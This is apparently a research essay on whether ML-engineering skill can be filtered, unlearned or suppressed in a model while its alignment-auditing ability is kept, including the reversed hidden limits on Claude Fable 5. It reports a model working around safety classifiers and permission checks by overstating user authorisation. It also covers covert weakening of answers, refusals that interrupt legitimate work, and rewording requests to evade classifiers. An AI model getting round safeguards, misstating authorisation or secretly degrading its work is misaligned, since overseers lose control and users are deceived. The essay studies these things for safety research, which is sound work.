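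A developer could likewise route practice on training-efficiency tasks to the engineering module. But ordinary debugging practice would still train the core. An experiment on a grid with 25 squares is also weak evidence about a language model. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning and similar post-training would strengthen the separation or weaken it.

### How much a module can separate

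Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it at the scale of a leading model or in a production training pipeline, and the experiments measured next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM could separate them cleanly.

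The children's stories already show some of this. Deleting the module for stories about deadlines cut the compute ratio on that topic to 0.61, but deleting the one for stories about past eras cut it only to 0.90. Models that had never read stories from either category scored almost the same, 0.64 and 0.90. The remaining stories evidently taught most of what there was to learn about past eras, and no choice of module could change that. Cloud and colleagues concede that removing one capability may necessarily harm another entangled with it. They claim only that gradient routing may do less of this harm for each unit of the unwanted capability it removes.

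Modules might still be a good way to find out how entangled alignment research and machine learning engineering are. A developer could assign one module to distributed training, another to new architectures and optimisers, and a third to small fine-tuning jobs, then delete them in different combinations and test how well each version audits another model. With filtering, each combination would need its own pretraining run. Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 20 modules on the children's stories, and general performance didn't fall as the number of modules grew.

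## Can the skill be unlearned after training?

Unlearning starts from a finished model, whereas filters and deletable modules require a developer to choose before pretraining what the model should not learn. A developer could therefore use unlearning on an existing model, and could wait until after post-training so that it also acts on what the model learned from programming practice. Most methods also cost far less than a new training run. But the weights that hold a finished model's engineering skill are also used for other abilities, and many methods suppress the skill without removing it.

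### Training in reverse

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model's error on the forget set rises. This damages other abilities as well, so developers usually add a penalty for errors on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss, called gradient difference, as

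L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

Training minimizes L, which raises the error on, say, papers about distributed training and lowers it on audits and threat models. A larger α protects the retain set more. Training may change any weight in the network.

A model can get worse at a text in many ways, most of which the developer doesn't want. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on a newer method, describes training a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This also weakened "Rome" as the capital of Italy, by about 75 per cent as much as it weakened "Paris". The training seemed mostly to damage the model's understanding of the word "capital". Training a model to fail at distributed training might likewise damage its understanding of "gradient" or "layer", which an auditor needs constantly.

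Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, targets the network's internal signals instead of its predictions. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe its loss as the sum of two squared errors. With a weight α on the second, it is

L = ‖h(x_f) − v‖² + α × ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) is the signal at a chosen layer when the model reads forget text, and v is a vector in a random direction. On retain text, h(x_r) is the signal in the model being modified and h₀(x_r) is the signal in the original model. The first term turns the signal into noise when the text is about engineering, and the second keeps it unchanged for everything else. Later layers then receive no useful signal about engineering, whatever knowledge they contain.

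RMU can preserve knowledge of a subject only if the model's activations on it differ from those on the forget set at the chosen layer. Those activations are probably similar for a paper on a more efficient attention mechanism and a paper on how attention heads copy names. The developer would need to include a lot of interpretability research in the retain set, or RMU would disrupt the model's activations on that research too.

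### Removing the neurons that handle code

Pruning deletes parts of the network. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) used it in an early attempt to remove a broad practical skill, coding, while keeping the ability to predict other text. The models tested included Meta's OPT and Galactica, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They had up to 6.9 billion parameters and were far worse at coding than current models.

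Most neurons in these networks are close to zero most of the time, so a neuron that is strongly active on code presumably does something for code. Pochinkov and Schoots gave each neuron a score:

score = (average activation on code) ÷ (average activation on other text + ε)

The averages use the absolute value of the activation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1. They deleted the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated this up to 50 times. Recalculating matters because other neurons sometimes take over the function of the deleted ones. The whole process ran on a single consumer graphics card.

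In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by around 35 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 per cent. By the time accuracy on code had fallen by around 80 per cent, accuracy on general text was down 20 per cent.

Pochinkov and Schoots also report that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, had risen 64-fold on code by the time it had doubled on general text. That ratio overstates the selectivity, because training measures error on a logarithmic scale, where a 64-fold rise is only six times as large as a doubling (log₂ 64 = 6 and log₂ 2 = 1). The pruning was still clearly selective, but doubling perplexity on general text would be a heavy loss for a research assistant.

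The table gives the largest gap found, in percentage points, between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text. Feed-forward neurons process each token separately, and attention neurons carry information between tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Trained with dropout | Feed-forward neurons deleted | Attention neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
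| Galactica | 1.3 billion | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected it to make skills harder to separate, by encouraging the network to keep spare copies of them, but skills were easier to separate in the models trained with dropout than in Pythia. A developer might therefore be able to train a model so that skills are easier to remove later, although the evidence is weak because it comes from only four models, which differ in many other ways.

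When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove Python and keep other programming languages, the two separated less well than code and general text had. This is the most important result for an alignment-only model because machine learning engineering and interpretability both involve writing code about neural networks, often in the same language and with the same libraries. They are probably at least as hard to separate as Python and other programming languages.

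Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method works only if a dataset neatly captures the skill. Public code repositories do this for coding, but material on machine learning engineering is scattered across papers, forum answers and general-purpose software. The method was also less selective on smaller models. Pochinkov and Schoots don't know whether they removed knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle text laid out as code. If they removed only that ability, a treated model might still design an optimiser in plain English. They did not test whether a model could relearn the skill, because retraining large models is expensive.

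Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) later ran that kind of test on a similar method in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. They deleted the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on other text, and they list this among the methods that failed. Deleting individual weights worked "dramatically better", which suggests that whole neurons are too coarse a unit, but unlearning with gradients worked better still. But they used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and Pochinkov and Schoots had found both Pythia and small models hard to prune, so deleting neurons might work better on larger models trained with dropout.

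### Small edits to every layer

SCALPEL, a method from January 2026, makes a small change throughout the network instead of deleting anything. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, start from the idea that one neuron can serve several skills and one skill can involve many layers. They leave each original weight matrix W as it is and add a low-rank edit:

W′ = W + s × BA

B is a tall matrix with two columns, A is a wide matrix with two rows, and s sets the strength of the edit. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, while B and A together contain 8,192. The edit can change what W does in only two directions.

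To choose the edit, Fu and colleagues use pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and train B and A to shrink the gap between them:

gap = log p(correct answer) − log p(incorrect answer)

A second term penalises any effect of the edit on general text, and two more keep the edit small and concentrated in few weights. The aim is a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones on the chosen task but otherwise behaves as before.

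SCALPEL removed five abilities, one at a time, from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model: translation, common sense, moral reasoning, analogies and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Accuracy on the chosen task fell by 20 to 43 percentage points. Perplexity on general text rose from 11.1 to at most 11.2, and the average score across 24 abilities fell from 0.50 to 0.47 at worst. Older techniques that locate the important components and add noise to them did much more harm. On the indirect-object task, one of them cut accuracy by 18 points and raised perplexity to 210. SCALPEL also reduced common-sense accuracy by 10 to 38 points in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

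The edit damages other abilities far less than pruning does, but the removal is also a more modest result. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, with a tenth held back for testing, so a fall of 20 points means getting four to eight more questions wrong. The model also only had to choose between two short answers, which is very different from repairing a training run over several hours. The main experiments didn't test coding or relearning. There is reason to expect quick relearning, because another edit of the same size, −s × BA, would exactly cancel the first. An attacker may therefore need to train only a few thousand numbers per matrix to restore the skill.

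SCALPEL could still help measure how entangled auditing is with machine learning engineering. Fu and colleagues found that edits for related tasks resembled each other, with language tasks grouped separately from reasoning tasks. A developer could train a separate edit to damage each skill, then compare the two edits. A strong resemblance would be evidence that the skills use the same parts of the network, which scores alone can't show.

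### What relearning brings back

Deeb and Roger ran their relearning test on versions of Llama 3 8B that they had treated with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. In the main results they kept only versions that lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set. They retrained each version on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others, then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

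The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88 per cent with every method. The need to protect other abilities doesn't explain this, because retraining still brought back most of the missing facts when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent.

Some methods were better at removing facts that the model had learned later. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented people's birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. That is close to complete removal, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to reverse.

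If that also holds for skills, a developer might find it easier to remove the engineering ability a model gained from practice in post-training than what it learned from reading in pretraining. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from one dataset of isolated facts, and reinforcement learning on long programming tasks is much more extensive than fine-tuning on birthdays.

The test doesn't cover skills such as coding, but evidence from biology, a broader subject, supports the same conclusion. Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model regained its biology knowledge several times faster than their models trained on filtered data learned it.

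### Blocking the updates that do damage

Gradient difference damages other abilities and then tries to repair them by training on the retain set. Sondej and colleagues prevent much of the damage instead, with a rule called disruption masking. At each step they calculate two updates for every weight. One, g_u, would make the model worse on the forget set, and the other, g_r, would make it better on the retain set. The rule is

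apply g_u if sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and otherwise leave the weight alone

For example, the rule allows lowering a weight if that would hurt the model's Python but slightly improve its ordinary English, and blocks the change if it would hurt both. The signs agree for about half of the weights, so a lot of unlearning can still happen. Sondej and colleagues take the sign of g_r from a running average over many batches of text rather than from a single batch.

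Their full method, MUDMAN, adds a copy of the model that continually relearns the forget set, and calculates g_u from that copy. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning stalls because a skill soon becomes dormant, and training then can't locate the weights that have to change. Relearning keeps the skill active in the copy. MUDMAN also rescales g_u so that unlearning doesn't slow down towards the end.

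Sondej and colleagues tried to remove Python from three models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters while preserving their ability to predict Wikipedia text. They stripped the comments from the Python code so that the models wouldn't unlearn English, and rejected any run that raised the error on Wikipedia by more than 0.05. They scored each method only after letting the model relearn Python. In one test on the smallest model, a Pythia model, the error on Python was still about 8.5 after 300 rounds of relearning. Guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 tokens that Pythia uses would give an error of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, so the model had recovered little of its ability to predict Python.

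This is the best published result for unlearning a practical skill after training, but several things make it look stronger than it is. An automated search tuned each method against the same relearning attack used to score it, so a different or longer attack might succeed. The claim that MUDMAN beats the previous best method by 40 per cent comes from a comparison with a simplified version of that method. A commenter on the progress report suggested that the team might not have done enough relearning, and found the results on dangerous biology surprisingly weak. The person who replied agreed that the drop in accuracy had been "underwhelming", and described a newer version that cut accuracy on the biology questions from 40 to 28 per cent, close to guessing, with very little damage to performance on general text.

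The retain set also made the test easier. Wikipedia articles contain hardly any programs, so few weights matter for both the articles and the skill being removed, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models could still write Java. Disruption masking can remove only the parts of the engineering skill that auditing doesn't share, so it would block many more updates if the retain set contained alignment research. If auditing and engineering used every weight in exactly the same way, g_u would always have the opposite sign to g_r, and masking would block every update and leave the engineering skill intact.

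### Copying the model into a fresh network

A model can retain part of a skill after unlearning even when its behaviour shows no sign of it. Lee and colleagues trained two models with 100 million parameters, one on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same word probabilities as the English-only one, on both Korean and English text, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights had kept something useful that its answers no longer showed.

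A third model, starting from random weights, was trained to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and here it passed on the behaviour without the dormant skill.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with a model that had unlearned Korean, because a developer wouldn't have a perfect teacher to copy. The fresh copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the forget set. The same was true in a second experiment, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

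The arithmetic experiment is closer to alignment research, because multiplication builds on addition. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the teacher, the model from which the copy is made. Maximising entropy, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on forget text, left a teacher that still solved 80 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3 per cent of the others. The teacher made with RMU solved 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent, and its copy was less resistant to relearning than the copy of the first teacher.

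Copying a model into a fresh network is nearly as expensive as training it again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

new weights = (1 − k) × unlearned weights + k × scaled random noise

The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it regains at least 95 per cent of its performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger k removes more of the dormant skill but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for that retraining. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, that would be 6 to 8 × 10²⁵ operations. UNDO saves much more on labelling, because the developer has to label only 0.01 per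 cent of the pretraining data.

A company that already distils a large model into a smaller one for everyday use could train the large model to unlearn the engineering skill first, at little extra cost. But a company that wants an alignment-only version of its best model would have to pay for most of another training run.

UNDO's results were less impressive on a realistic subject. Lee and colleagues applied a mild form of it to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame too little training, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

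Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes, so if unlearning has made the teacher a poor auditor, the student will be one too. If the teacher still shows the skill when questioned indirectly, the student can learn it from those answers.

### What true unlearning would have to lose

*Position*, a 2026 paper on the term "machine unlearning", strictly defines unlearning as matching the result of retraining without the forget set. It classes gradient ascent as suppressing outputs and RMU as obfuscating internal signals, so neither counts as unlearning under its definition.

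The paper's main example is a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and later has to make its model unlearn them. After unlearning, the model might fail on every problem in that dataset and still be better at new problems because of the original training. True unlearning would have to remove that improvement as well.

True unlearning of machine learning papers also removes the alignment ability a model learned from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model finds the hidden goal in 80 of 100 audits and solves 60 of 100 engineering tasks. A model retrained without those papers finds it in 70 audits and solves 25 tasks. It does worse at auditing because the papers taught the ordinary model something about auditing, and it can still solve some engineering tasks because it learned some engineering from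 mathematics and ordinary code. True unlearning must bring the ordinary model to these same scores, but the developer of an alignment-only model wants scores close to 80 and 0.

So the strict definition suits the proposal badly. It requires giving up ten audits that the developer wanted to keep, and it also protects the model's ability to do the remaining 25 engineering tasks. *Position* accepts the second consequence, arguing that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to use information that the permitted data also contains.

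Scores of 80 and 0 could still be possible, because the argument concerns only what to call a method and what to compare it with. Someone who learned algebra from a physics textbook can forget the physics and keep the algebra. An auditor that learned from optimiser papers to change one thing at a time could likewise keep the habit after losing its knowledge of optimisers. But if the auditor finds hidden goals by working out what a particular optimiser would have rewarded, the knowledge and the ability are the same thing, and no method can remove one and keep the other.

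The paper also cites experiments in which researchers tried to make a model unlearn data planted to cause misbehaviour, and the misbehaviour often survived. The developer of an alignment-only model would want to remove engineering skill while keeping auditing skill, but current methods give little control over which of the two persists.

The comparison with a retrained model is still worth making, because it would show how much of a model's auditing ability comes from engineering papers. *Position* accepts a smaller retraining study as a substitute when retraining the full model is too expensive. A developer could train two modest models, one without those papers, and have both perform the same audits. But the models would have to be large enough to do any auditing, which rules out most of the sizes in the experiments described here.

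## Can the model be fine-tuned or steered to withhold the skill?

A developer who can't remove machine learning engineering skill cleanly could settle for a model that has the skill but doesn't use it. Suppression requires few resources, and the developer can apply it to some requests and not others. It also appears to be the only approach a company has tried on AI development skill in a public product. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with building advanced language models. After strong protests, it announced within two days that it would replace the limits.

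### Refusals, low-rank edits and steering vectors

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline requests from the forget set and to answer everything else normally. The skill survives because of how a model writes. It produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a good answer is

p(answer) = p(opening words) × p(rest of the answer, given the opening)

Refusal training can succeed by changing only how the model begins its answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a stalled training run, and the model's internal score for starting to help is 5 points higher than its score for starting to refuse. If those are the only two options, it helps with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3 per cent. If refusal training reverses the gap, the model helps only 0.7 per cent of the time. But when it does help, its advice may be as good as before, because the training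 didn't require the rest of the answer to get worse.

The developer could also train the model to give mediocre engineering advice, but this changes the rest of the answer too. The model may still be able to give good advice and have only learned not to, so a little further fine-tuning could bring the good advice back.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the model's own weights alone. Its commonest form uses the same kind of low-rank edit as SCALPEL:

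W′ = W + BA

A company can store the edit separately and apply it only to requests it wants to limit. The skill remains in W, and even an active edit leaves most of what W does unchanged. When Ax = 0, the layer's output for the input x is the same as before, because W′x = Wx + B(Ax) = Wx. If W has 8,192 columns and A has 16 rows, this holds for at least 8,176 of the 8,192 independent directions of x.

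Steering doesn't involve the weights at all. While the network runs, software adds a fixed vector to the internal signal at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

To find v, a developer can average the signals over many poor engineering answers and subtract the average over good ones. The number α controls the strength, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

A toy example shows that steering, like removal, can damage neighbouring skills. Suppose the signal is (4, 3), and later layers read engineering knowledge along the direction (1, 0) and auditing knowledge along (0.6, 0.8). The engineering reading is 4, and the auditing reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Steering with v = (−1, 0) and α = 4 changes the signal to (0, 3). The engineering reading falls to 0, as intended, but the auditing reading halves to 2.4. If the auditing direction were (0, 1), perpendicular to the engineering direction,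 the auditing reading would have stayed at 3.

With suppression, though, this damage occurs only while the edit or the vector is switched on. If a developer can correctly identify which requests call for machine learning engineering, they can switch suppression on only for those, and the model can keep its full ability for everything else, however entangled the skills are.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

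Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 in two forms with the same weights. According to Anthropic's launch *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that touch on risky areas of cybersecurity or biology and hand them to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when this happens.

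The original version of the card also described limits on help with "frontier LLM development", or building the most advanced language models. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, reproduced the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and the design of machine learning chips. Fable 5 would still answer questions on these subjects, but less effectively, and users would see no notice. Anthropic listed steering vectors, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and prompt modification (changing the text the model receives) as possible methods, but did not say which it was using.

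Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also expected the limits to hardly change the model's behaviour, except to make it less useful for developing frontier models.

Anthropic gave the pace of AI development as its reason, but admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop a company willing to break them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later said its main targets were foreign adversaries.

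The card's only evidence about side effects is in a section on the model's welfare. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures, and that the model showed apparent distress as a result. The version it launched did not increase these signs of distress. Anthropic doesn't say which method the prototypes used or what the model was working on when its reasoning failed. Still, an intervention aimed at one skill evidently disrupted the model's ability to think a problem through, at least until Anthropic adjusted it. The toy example suggests this would happen if engineering shares its directions with general reasoning.

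### Protest and reversal

Most of the anger was about secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explains that users could ask for help, get a deliberately weakened answer and never find out. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. He thought the hidden limits protected Anthropic's market position more than anyone's safety.

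Other critics, three of whom Goldman quotes, objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports concern about academic benchmarking and AI research in the public interest.

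Hidden limits are a particular problem for evaluations. If Fable 5 answers a question about distributed training poorly, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the limit is on. If the limit is on, the test will understate what the model can do without it, which is usually what a safety test has to establish.

Anthropic announced the change on the evening after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Flagged requests made through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop restrictions on AI development altogether.

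### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic says it had hidden the limits because hidden safeguards can target fewer requests and make very few mistakes. It adds that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. After the change, Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests while the company worked on improvements.

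Mowshowitz explains that a visible switch to another model shows users exactly which requests the classifier catches, so anyone who wants to get past it can reword the request and try again. To stop them, the developer has to catch a much wider range of requests, including many innocent ones.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 requests come from people building rival models, and that the classifier always catches both. Anthropic estimates that the hidden limits affect 0.03 per cent of requests, or 3 in 10,000, so 1 of those 3 would be innocent. If the visible classifier has to flag ten times as many, it would catch the same 2 requests along with 28 innocent ones. The share of flagged requests that come from people building rival models would fall from 67 per cent to 7 per cent.

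Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the visible version is better, even if it affects ten times as many requests and organisations. With hidden limits, every odd answer about machine learning makes users suspect sabotage, including the many whose requests never trigger the limits. A user who sees the switch at least knows what happened and still gets an answer from a good model.

This trade-off should be milder for an alignment-only model inside an AI company. The company knows who its users are, can read their requests afterwards, and can ask why someone keeps rewording a question about pretraining. It therefore has less need to widen the filter than Anthropic had when it was trying to stop determined outsiders who could open new accounts.

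### The effect on safety research

Alignment researchers would be among the first to suffer from an overly broad filter, because their work often resembles machine learning engineering. No false positive rate on safety research appears to be public for this safeguard, but in a related test, Anthropic measured how often its models refused single requests for help with code that plainly served AI safety research. Mythos 5 refused least often. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but still less often than the earlier models tested.

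That result is less reassuring than it looks. The card's list of corrections doesn't mention this test, so the figures presumably date from the launch, when the limits on AI development weakened the model's answers instead of making it refuse. A test that counts refusals wouldn't detect a weakened answer. The test also used single requests, so it didn't cover the long projects in which an interpretability researcher might need to train a small network or speed up an experiment.

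The estimate of 0.03 per cent of traffic isn't much help either, because most people who use Claude aren't doing AI research. If alignment research made up 0.1 per cent of traffic, and every affected request came from alignment researchers, the limits would have affected 30 per cent of their requests. The real share is probably far lower, but the published figure can't rule out a serious effect on a small group.

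Some users suggested online that interpretability and red-teaming work (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) was setting off the filters. Mowshowitz, who quotes two of them, presumes they were mostly joking or guessing. Their posts are weak evidence and don't show which filter was responsible.

Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 coding tasks, gives better evidence of how a visible filter can interrupt ordinary technical work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9 per cent of attempts and finished those tasks with Opus 4.8. The limits on AI development didn't yet cause fallbacks, so other filters presumably did, most likely the one for cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7. Falling back therefore erased about 70 per cent of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 (3.7 of 5.3 points), though differences this small could partly be chance. A filter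 for machine learning engineering would also have to pick out a skill based on general coding, and it could interrupt just as much legitimate work.

### One set of weights

The Fable 5 case provides little evidence about whether the two skills can be separated inside a network. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's engineering skill. The safeguard separates requests, which is easier.

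Some of the skill is visible even with the safeguards on. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 came first on FrontierSWE, which gives models 20 hours for each of 17 very large engineering problems. The problems include designing new training optimisers, a skill that belongs in the forget set of an alignment-only model. The ranking covers all 17 problems, so we can't tell from it how well Fable 5 did on optimisers.

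The case is more informative about where a developer would draw the line. Pipelines, infrastructure and chip design are the parts of machine learning engineering furthest from alignment research. Anthropic says its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. This resembles the division by scale considered earlier, with large training runs in the forget set and small fine-tuning jobs in the retain set. Anthropic evidently thought a classifier could make this distinction. It was confident that the hidden version would affect few innocent requests, but it expected the visible version to make more mistakes.

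The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is also a capable engineer. Its agents trained away misbehaviour for Chen and colleagues and did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues. Handing a request to it replaces a stronger general model with a weaker one, not with a model that is good at audits and bad at pretraining.

Howard's objection matters for the original proposal, which is meant to restrict the developer as well as its customers. Anthropic built the safeguard to avoid speeding up other companies, and its own staff could keep using the model for research. A company that controls a steering vector, a low-rank edit or a classifier can switch it off in a moment. A company that filters or unlearns the skill can also use an untreated copy of the model, but reversing suppression takes no training. An outside body enforcing the restriction would have to monitor how the company runs its models.

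The model itself may also get round a safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An alignment researcher's assistant could do the same with an engineering filter if the quickest way to finish an audit were to make the training code faster.

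### The safeguard since June

Anthropic kept the AI-development safeguard in some form until at least September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again share their weights. In one test of Fable 5.1 with its filters on, Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations, each generally containing many simulated conversations. Requests that the AI research filter blocked went to a newer fallback model, Claude Opus 5. Using fallbacks made Fable 5.1's behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the replacement models were less well aligned, though Anthropic notes that they were also less able to help with anything dangerous.

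That last advantage may no longer hold for AI research. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated that model as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research and development. If Opus 5.5 became the fallback and had no such filter, a blocked request would go to a model at least as good at the work.

It is unclear whether the safeguard still exists. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers the versions released on 9 November, which also share one underlying model. In the statement quoted there, Anthropic mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI development. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biology can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, but an alignment researcher whose work set off an AI-development filter might not qualify for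 them.

### Chinese models with less hacking skill

In November 2026 several Chinese developers worked on a similar problem in cybersecurity. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

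Attack and defence skills in cybersecurity are at least as hard to separate as machine learning engineering and auditing. Whether people want to repair a flaw in a program or exploit it, they first have to find it, and they need to read code closely and understand how systems fail. A model that had lost much of its ability to attack and had become better at defence would be the closest existing thing to an alignment-only model.

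The reports don't establish that such a model exists. Ding and Anderson give no test scores and don't explain how the developers reduced the offensive skill. The skill is still in the weights if the developers trained their models to refuse, but it may be partly absent if they removed material from the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, recommends removing material on cyber offence from the training data as a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says no current method can completely eliminate the risk.

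The choice of method matters more for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can put a classifier in front of it, but people who run their own copy can leave the classifier out and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Alibaba avoided this by not releasing the weights of its latest Qwen model, so users can't customise the full version.

Anthropic says it lets every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, while its classifiers block riskier cyber work. An alignment-only model could similarly be allowed to read training code and find faults in it, but not to make the code faster. That distinction is harder to apply, because repairing a fault in training code often makes the code faster too.

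## Could the model rebuild the skill from what it keeps?

Even a model that had truly lost machine learning engineering might be able to rebuild it, because the skill consists largely of other skills. An engineer who makes training more efficient uses calculus to work out how each weight should change, linear algebra to organise the arithmetic, programming to implement it, and profiling (measuring where a program spends its time and memory) to find waste. Much of the rest is trial and error. An alignment researcher needs most of this too, so an alignment-only model would keep nearly all the component skills.

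Unlike relearning, rebuilding leaves the weights unchanged. The model works out the missing methods, finds them by experiment or reads them in its prompt.

### Tigers and zebras

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest pieces, and theorems, which combine them. In the paper's example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model must keep "big" and "striped" to represent zebras, so anyone can restore the concept by describing a tiger as a big striped cat.

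For an alignment-only model, the tiger might be a faster attention mechanism and the zebra an analysis of which attention heads copy names. Both depend on matrix multiplication and the equation for attention. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the model never saw the forbidden subject in training, so a better unlearning method can't solve it. They conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

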